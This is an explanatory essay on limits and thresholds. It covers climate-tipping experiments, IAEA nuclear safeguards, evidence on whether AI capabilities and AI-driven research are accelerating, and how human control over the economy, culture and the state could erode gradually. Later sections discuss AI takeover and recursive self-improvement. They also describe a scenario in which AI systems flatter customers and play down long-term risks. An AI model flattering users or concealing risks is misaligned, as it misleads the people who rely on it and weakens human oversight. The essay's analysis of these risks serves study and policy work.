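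The payoffs explain most of this difference. Without a threshold, a cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and brings the whole group €0.50, but the buyer gets only €0.05 of that. Everyone is better off if all contribute than if none do, yet each person earns more by contributing nothing. This is the free-rider problem, which economists also call a prisoners' dilemma.

If there is a known threshold of 150 chips and the other nine students each give 15, the tenth can also give 15, at a cost of €6, and finish with €12.50. Giving nothing saves the €6, but the group then misses the threshold and the tenth student finishes with €2.75, so cheating no longer pays. A bad outcome in which nobody contributes is still possible, because no one person can buy 150 chips, so the students have to trust one another enough to aim for the good one. Talking helps a great deal with coordination problems like this.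 In the groups with a known threshold, 98% of students gave at least what they had pledged. Two groups missed the threshold, each because one member gave far less than promised.

If the threshold may lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, which brings the chip's value to €0.20 with the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so students again have an incentive to free-ride, even though each chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Only 18% of students kept their pledges. They had proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, 166 chips on average compared with 152, but contributed about half as much.

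The same arithmetic implies that a small amount of uncertainty should do little damage. If the range is only 10 chips wide, each expensive chip lowers the chance of a €15 loss by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 and more than covers its cost. With these payoffs, cooperation should hold until the range is about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with ten groups for each:

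| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The results for the first and last rows match those from 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups. The collapse between the second and third rows means that research which narrows the range of a threshold may not change anyone's behaviour until the range is narrow enough.

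Fear of a catastrophe at an uncertain threshold still led people to contribute more than they did with no threshold, but not enough to prevent the catastrophe. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups contributed an average of 49 chips when they faced only gradual losses, 77 when the threshold was uncertain, and 151 when it was known.

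The participants were students who played once for small sums, with identical incentives and no way to punish anyone. Governments meet repeatedly, and some would lose much more than others from the disaster or from the measures needed to prevent it. The point at which cooperation collapsed depends on payoffs invented for the experiment and should not guide any real treaty. The mechanism is more general, since it requires only that each party's contribution clearly matters when the threshold is known and makes little difference when it is not.

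Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". When the threshold is uncertain, people have to enforce the agreement themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest penalties like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which can make joining worthwhile as long as others join. Negotiators can set an exact limit even if scientists cannot locate the threshold, but the free-rider problem remains unless crossing the limit brings its own penalty.

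### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, has used such a limit for decades to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which needs further processing first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

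These figures allow for losses in manufacturing and are not critical masses. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating them as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its member states' expense. The limit therefore depends on the inspection budget as well as on physics, and a state might be able to make a weapon with less material than the IAEA is looking for.

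The IAEA also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for oxides and similar compounds. Material inside spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

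*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the diverted material into weapon components. But the guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, so a state that took uranium metal the day after an inspection could in theory finish the components before the next one. Cameras and seals help detect diversions between inspections.

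A state could also take material slowly. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Frequent inspections address abrupt diversion. For protracted diversion, inspectors compare the material that should be in a plant with what they can measure there, which is closer to carbon accounting. Measurement error matters more for this method. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

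All of this depends on inspectors having access. Iran's last reported stockpile includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to verify the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November 2026, the monthly check was about sixteen months late. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot continue under the threat of further attacks.

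Iran declared an enrichment plant on 12 June 2025 that inspectors have never seen. The IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Detection alone does not stop a weapons programme. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Thirteen years is far longer than it takes to convert nuclear material into weapon components, so governments had time to act, but they had no response that worked.

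### What a limit needs

Any limit of this kind, including the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, depends on four conditions:

1. Someone can measure the variable that leads to the harm.
2. The threshold is at least roughly known.
3. The limit is far enough below the threshold to allow for errors and delays.
4. The response takes effect before the variable can reach the threshold.

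The lake model shows how the conditions together determine the trigger. Suppose the load rises by 0.002 a year, officials measure it once a year with a possible error of 0.004, and a new sewage plant takes five years to build. In the worst case, the load passes the trigger just after a measurement, so the plant opens six years later, after the load has risen by 0.012. Subtracting that rise and the measurement error from the threshold of 0.0735 gives a trigger of 0.0575.

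That assumes b is exactly 0.52. If it might be as low as 0.50, the lake could flip at a load of 0.067, and the trigger has to drop to 0.051. A possible error of 4% in one property of the lake therefore lowers the trigger by more than 10%. The margin would have to be larger still to allow for storms.

The limit has to include the margin, because people tend to use everything a limit allows. Groups that knew they needed 150 chips contributed 151 on average, which would have been disastrous if the true figure had been 155. Similarly, in the analysis by Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, a policy that maximises net economic benefits can move a lake towards its tipping point, depending on how it values farm profits and clean water.

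This arrangement can fail if the load rises quickly. If it rises by 0.01 a year instead of 0.002, it will grow by 0.06 in the six years before the plant opens. The trigger would then have to be about 0.003, so officials would need to start building when the lake was still almost pristine and nobody could see a problem. Alternatively, they could build the plant in advance and leave it idle. If it can start within a month, the trigger can go back up to about 0.052, but someone has to pay for a plant that may never run.

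## Whether AI capabilities advance in jumps

Limits on AI would come too late if capabilities rose sharply between one test and the next, just as a sewage plant that takes five years to build cannot protect a lake if pollution will pass the threshold in one. People who say that AI has jumped may mean that a new model scores much higher on some test, or that it has a practical effect no earlier model had. They may also mean only that a company has told outsiders about a model its staff had already been using.

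Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using by March 2026, was arguably a jump in all three senses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose by more than eight months' worth of progress in two months. In its first weeks of use on the world's most important software, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The public learned about these advances after Anthropic did.

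The jump in the score is the least certain of these. Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to the tests it runs itself. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one step at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the data look more like a lasting acceleration.

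### Emergent abilities

The argument over sudden jumps in scores dates from 2022, when models were far weaker. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, got almost every simple sum wrong until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

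Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method had created most of these jumps. The arithmetic test gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit instead, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing models just by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

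Tasks with many steps have the same effect. Suppose a model must get every step right, its errors are independent, and each new model is two percentage points more accurate per step:

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 54% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 66% | 13% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |

On the long task, the first improvement raises the success rate by one percentage point and the last raises it by 23. Someone who recorded only the final column might conclude after three models that the ability was years away. If they also recorded accuracy per step, they could calculate that success would reach 50% when that accuracy reached 98.6%.

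So Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a better measure can make many jumps predictable. But partial credit matters little to a company under cyberattack, because an attacker gains nothing from an intrusion that fails at step 49. The practical effect can therefore still arrive abruptly. It may also arrive earlier than the score suggests, because attackers can try repeatedly. The third model scores only 4.5% on the long task, but an attacker using it for 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time.

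Forecasting from individual steps also requires knowing what the steps are. Testers can list them for a familiar kind of cyberattack, but not for an attack that nobody has thought of.

### Pretraining loss

Most frontier models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with a sentence that ends in "chocolate". The model reads the earlier words and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). If "chocolate" gets 25%, the loss on that token is −ln(0.25), or 1.39, and if it gets 50%, the loss is 0.69. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a test set. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a loss of 1.39 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing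 among four equally likely tokens.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own series of these measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI, and hopes that developers will use loss to set shared safety standards. Loss gives partial credit on every token, so it should not produce the artificial jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

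In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. They fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

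These numbers look small because they are averages per token. A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. These gains compound over many tokens, as the gains per step do in the table above. A passage of 100 tokens becomes about 9 times as probable with the first fall and about 6 million times as probable with the second.

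An ordinary backlog could explain much of the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, around March 2026, the gains from two years of research arrived at once. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a new model in similar terms. If this is right, the earlier rate of 0.022 includes the stalled years and is too low to serve as a baseline, and the recent rate may not last. But for anyone relying on a limit, gains from a backlog that arrive within a few months are just as sudden as gains from a breakthrough.

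*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, found that capabilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But neither METR's index, MCI, nor ECI shows the break from trend seen in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while many benchmarks let a model write out long reasoning before it answers. A model that predicts much better but gains less from reasoning at length could have a very low loss and an unremarkable benchmark score.

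Capabilities can also improve while loss stays roughly the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has a model practise tasks and reinforces whatever succeeds. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage does not affect pretraining loss. A limit based only on loss would therefore have missed the change from GPT-4o to o3.

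Benchmarks can also miss changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models such as o3, but that one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

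### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Unlike a backlog, an acceleration that AI itself causes might not run out. METR looked for such an acceleration inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data for eleven weeks and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

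Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes wide uncertainty even for the benchmark behind this conclusion. METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version of ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably mattered when the speed-up began in late 2025.

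METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but it also means that companies have a commercial reason to hide the evidence regulators most need for judging the pace of AI.

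The difference between a 1.9-fold and a twofold speed-up in AI progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant but below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

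By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody can say in which month the true figure passed 2, because reasonable estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9.

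AI may not have caused most of the acceleration. In a long-running LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a second, separate acceleration, we might expect the industry's leading edge to be moving four times as fast as before, but it is not. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. This is a serious alternative, although the redacted evidence might rule it out.

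### Whether automated research could cause a jump

Better AI could speed up AI research, which would in turn produce better AI. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Cotra estimates how much AI has sped up research so far. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If compute is growing no faster than before and the overall rate of progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.

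Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, output grows with the square root of each, so making two to three times as many discoveries with the same computing power requires four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If each new model multiplies their work further, superintelligence would arrive within a year by naive extrapolation.

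Squaring the speed-up also magnifies any error in it. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the square is only about 2. Staff estimates are weak evidence for the speed-up, since developers often overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that AI is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a separate project, Claude agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

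Anthropic also looked at moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step. Mythos Preview proposed a better one in 64% of these cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time.

The work that AI cannot speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that would have taken 100 days then takes 28, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days. Anthropic has already met this limit, because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

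Adding more AI researchers may not speed up AI progress much, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this constraint could matter more once automation makes research labour plentiful, although better ways of coordinating agents would loosen it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan does not expect the automation of tasks to cause a discontinuity, because AI still has to learn from the outside world. As Cotra summarises his argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its makers can fix the failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Developers cannot avoid this by hiring a thousand times as many AI researchers.

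The argument is strongest for products that deal with people and physical objects. It is weaker for AI research itself, much of which takes place inside data centres, where a program can check whether new code runs faster. An AI could therefore improve quickly at mathematics, programming and cyberattacks while remaining mediocre at arranging travel, so slow progress on everyday tasks would be little reassurance to anyone trying to limit dangerous capabilities.

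Even inside data centres, much of research is hard to check automatically. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but could not tell when an approach had failed and they needed to start over. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

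The evidence supports sustained acceleration better than an imminent discontinuity. The main question is whether AI will learn to choose good research directions, the way it learned to write good code. If it does, the human share of the work could shrink quickly, and by Amdahl's law that share would then limit the overall speedup much less.

### Sudden discovery and slow repair

A single discovery can have a large practical effect even if capabilities improve smoothly, because coming close to breaking a code does not break it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are mathematical and have always existed. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods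 and the exact dates of discovery.

Outsiders had learned that something was wrong only three days earlier, when the US National Security Agency called for national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography. The new weaknesses do not affect these newer methods, which mathematicians designed to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Cloudflare, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Cloudflare's head advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Those two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

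Replacing cryptography usually takes many years. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. It proposed retiring the older methods by 2035. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a function once common in digital signatures, and a practical attack was demonstrated in 2017. NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. Even after a standard exists, someone has to update each bank's systems, each browser and each card reader, and some old equipment cannot run the new software.

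Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but now aim to finish it in the first half of 2027. Both companies have skilled engineers, full knowledge of the problem and a strong incentive, so most organisations will probably need longer. If any of the weaknesses allow decryption, updating a system will not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

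A capability evaluation would have given little warning here. If testers ask a model to find a flaw in a widely used code and it succeeds, whoever has the result already knows the flaw. Testers could watch for progress on deliberately weakened codes, but they would have to guess how much harder the real ones are. Already having a replacement helped most. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and their work happened to protect against this threat too, which arrived first.

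### How large a jump a limit can absorb

The lake calculation can include jumps. Whatever part of the gap between trigger and threshold is left after allowing for test errors and ordinary growth is available for a jump:

Largest jump = (threshold − trigger) − test error − growth rate × (time between tests + lead time)

The gap between a trigger and the threshold above it can be measured in months of progress at the current pace. Suppose a developer tests every three months, safeguards take four months to install, and the test may be wrong by two months' worth of progress. These add up to nine months, so a trigger set twelve months below the threshold leaves room for a jump of three extra months. Mythos Preview was a jump of six extra months, if it made eight months' progress in two as estimated. That would have been too large for a twelve-month gap and would have required one of fifteen months.

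METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon of Claude models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, so the horizon grows about 20-fold in fifteen months. If the danger began with tasks that take a person 40 hours, a response that needed fifteen months would have to start when models could manage two-hour tasks. Many people would probably consider that premature.

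A lasting acceleration can make the limit inadequate even without a jump. If the pace doubles, the seven months of testing and installation bring fourteen months of progress at the old rate. Adding two months for test error gives sixteen, which exceeds the gap. Having safeguards ready before the test solves this. The limit then needs to cover only fourteen months: six of progress between tests, two for test error and six for the jump.

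A developer can also test each model before anyone uses it and withhold it until safeguards are ready, so that a jump delays the model's release instead of causing harm. This fails if the danger begins during the developer's own testing, if someone steals the model, or if a less careful competitor makes the same jump.

No trigger could give enough warning to replace cryptographic methods in time. If replacing them takes five years, the horizon doubles about 17 times in the meantime. For the work to be finished by the time the horizon reaches a threshold of 40 hours, the trigger would have to be set at tasks that take a person one second.

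## How human control could erode slowly

Capability limits are meant to stop models that can do something dangerous, so they help much less if people lose control by using models that passed every test. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through gradual disempowerment, without any AI system deceiving anyone or trying to seize power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand one task after another to AI because each handover helped them. Eventually people would have little influence over the economy, culture or the state.

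The argument has six steps, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, sets out in similar form:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because they depend on human work, thought and participation.
2. AI comes to do much of this work better or more cheaply, so it replaces people.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
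4. Formal controls, such as voting and consumer choice, also weaken.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely.
6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process. In the extreme case, humanity dies out.

The first step has some historical support. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in February 1918, during a war that depended on men as soldiers and women as munitions workers. But being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people and treated them brutally. People gain influence when they can withhold what an institution needs, by striking, leaving, refusing an order or shopping elsewhere, and withholding it achieves little if AI can supply the same thing.

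### The economy

In a hypothetical town of 50,000 people, call centres employ 5,000 at $30,000 a year each. A new AI system can handle the calls for a fifth of the cost. The first company to buy it cuts its prices, and its competitors have to follow or lose customers. Within a few years, only 500 agents remain. The early adopters do well, and nobody involved intends to weaken the town. 80,000 Hours expects the erosion of human control to begin this way.

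Along with their wages, the agents lose the power to strike, move to a rival or refuse to read out a script that misleads elderly customers. A manager who wants to use that script now only has to change the AI's instructions. The AI may also refuse if its developer trained it to, but the developer, rather than anyone in the town, makes that choice.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people would still own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He expects economic power to become extremely concentrated, but still held by humans.

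This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but it doesn't help the 4,500 former agents unless they own shares or somebody chooses to support them. In Chin's version of the process, displaced workers eventually can't afford basic necessities. Owners would also depend more on the state to protect their property, because they couldn't fall back on working if they lost it.

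Owning something is also different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King decides neither the taxes nor how the government spends them. Company boards could end up in a similar position. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet, because the AI had the better strategy. After that happens a few times, the board may stop overruling it. However, Charles I fought a civil war over royal power and was beheaded in 1649, so the comparison gives little reason to think today's owners would give up control without a struggle.

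### Culture

A town's newspaper closes, and residents switch to a news feed that AI writes for each reader. The company that runs the feed adjusts it to keep people reading. Celebrity stories hold attention longer than stories about the town council's budget, so the feed stops covering the budget. Readers like the feed and pay nothing for it.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that in the longer term, if AI does the work and produces the culture, harmful ideas could spread without weakening the economy that supports them. Davidson considers this one of their best points. In the past, ideas that stopped people from working or having children tended to die out with the people who held them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost disappeared.

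Davidson replies that people with money would still decide which culture sells. Those who chose entertainment and advice that helped them flourish would visibly do better, and others would copy them. Such copying probably works against obvious harms, such as a game that makes people miss work. It works less well if the feed changes what readers consider a good life, because they would then judge who was flourishing by the altered standards.

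### The state

Suppose the town council used to raise $60 million a year, half of it from the call-centre agents. Each agent contributed $6,000, so if 1,000 of them left because the schools were bad, the council would lose a tenth of its revenue. After automation, a new data centre pays the council $40 million a year, and total revenue rises to $73 million. The council now loses little if former agents leave, and may even save money on services. If the data centre's owner threatens to leave, the council risks losing 55% of its revenue.

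Former agents can still vote in elections that are as free as ever, but those elections change less than they used to. Voters may elect councillors who promise to change how the town handles benefit claims, but an AI system now handles the claims, and nobody at the town hall understands it well enough to change it safely. Voters also know less about the council than they did when the newspaper covered it.

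Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines in 1986 partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds in Manila. A ruler with automated police and weapons would not face that problem.

Oil-producing countries are a partial test of what happens when a state depends less on its citizens. Governments funded mainly by oil tend to be less democratic than those funded mainly by taxes, although scholars dispute how much of the difference oil causes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large new source of money. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, so its example does not show what would happen if a state no longer needed that work.

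According to Davidson, this process would still leave some people in charge. A few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning they reliably did what their users intended, those leaders could ask where things were heading and get a truthful answer. They would not want to lose power, and since there are so few of them, they could probably agree on how to keep it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solving alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

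A truthful warning helps only if the person who receives it gains by acting on it. Climate scientists have given governments accurate warnings for decades, and the world is still about to pass 1.5 °C of warming. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that faced only gradual losses contributed about a third as much as groups that knew where a catastrophe would begin. An AI adviser could tell every leader the truth, and each might still do better by carrying on as before. However, Davidson's point about small numbers is relevant, because a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate more easily than students who play a game once.

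People may also not want to be warned. Davidson makes the best case he can for the opposing view and finds it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and customers increasingly choose systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who still want the truth use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks.

Given Davidson's objections, well-aligned AI seems unlikely to leave every human powerless. But the objections are much weaker evidence that most people would keep their influence, and Davidson accepts that the process could concentrate power in a small elite without anyone deliberately seizing it. To the people who lost their influence, it may not matter much whether a few owners rule or no human does.

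### Would people notice and turn back?

Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later. It might be too late to respond to an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup by the time it became obvious, but a slow loss of influence would give people years to study the problem, with powerful AI to help them solve it. Millions of AI systems could also be working on alignment, so mildly misaligned AI might not stay misaligned for long.

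Jedlička also expects people to respond, but thinks their response will depend on how they interpret events as well as on what AI actually does to them. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. People could similarly turn against AI before it did much harm. They could also blame real harm on the wrong cause. If the town's residents attribute the lost call-centre jobs to foreign competition, they may campaign for tariffs and do nothing about the AI systems.

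Even a correct diagnosis may come late. At the start, the agents could stop nearly all calls by going on strike, but few would see a reason to. By the time the case for a strike is obvious, the remaining 500 agents can stop only a small share of calls. By then, the newspaper that would have reported on the strike has closed, and the council depends on the data centre. As with the polluted lake, returning to the earlier level of automation may not restore the earlier situation.

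This weakens the case for waiting. A slow process gives people more time to respond, but they may lose some of the tools they would need before it ends. Local newspapers and the ability to strike, for example, are easier to protect than to restore after they are lost.

### Whether the result would be existential

A permanent loss of influence might not be a catastrophe. Davidson points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI. 80,000 Hours also accepts that some versions could look like a utopia, where benevolent AI runs society well and people are happy. It worries more about people handing over control unintentionally, in ways that few of them would endorse. For example, AI systems without conscious experience might gradually replace humanity, or fierce competition between digital agents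 might leave little of value.

People can live well even when they have little control. The town could give former agents generous benefits for 50 years and then stop, and they would have no way to make it start again. Whether this counts as existential depends partly on how confident one is that the generosity will last, and nobody has good grounds for much confidence over centuries.

Kasirzadeh describes a more violent ending, in which a cyberattack hits power grids in 2040. The scenario is called "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a universal basic income, so mass unemployment continues, while the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. When the power fails, years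 of fabricated news have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a regional crisis can become global. This is a good argument that crises can spread fast, but it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent, since the world recovered from the pandemic's economic disruption within a few years.

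The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage, because a model that includes the connections between systems can show what to monitor. But the monitoring may still fail. In O'Brien and colleagues' study of lakes, which are much simpler than societies, most early-warning indicators did no better than a coin toss.

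### Evidence from chatbot conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool, to rate each conversation for three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs.** The conversation could leave the user with a false picture of reality.
- **Distorted value judgements.** The user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
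- **Distorted actions.** The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values.

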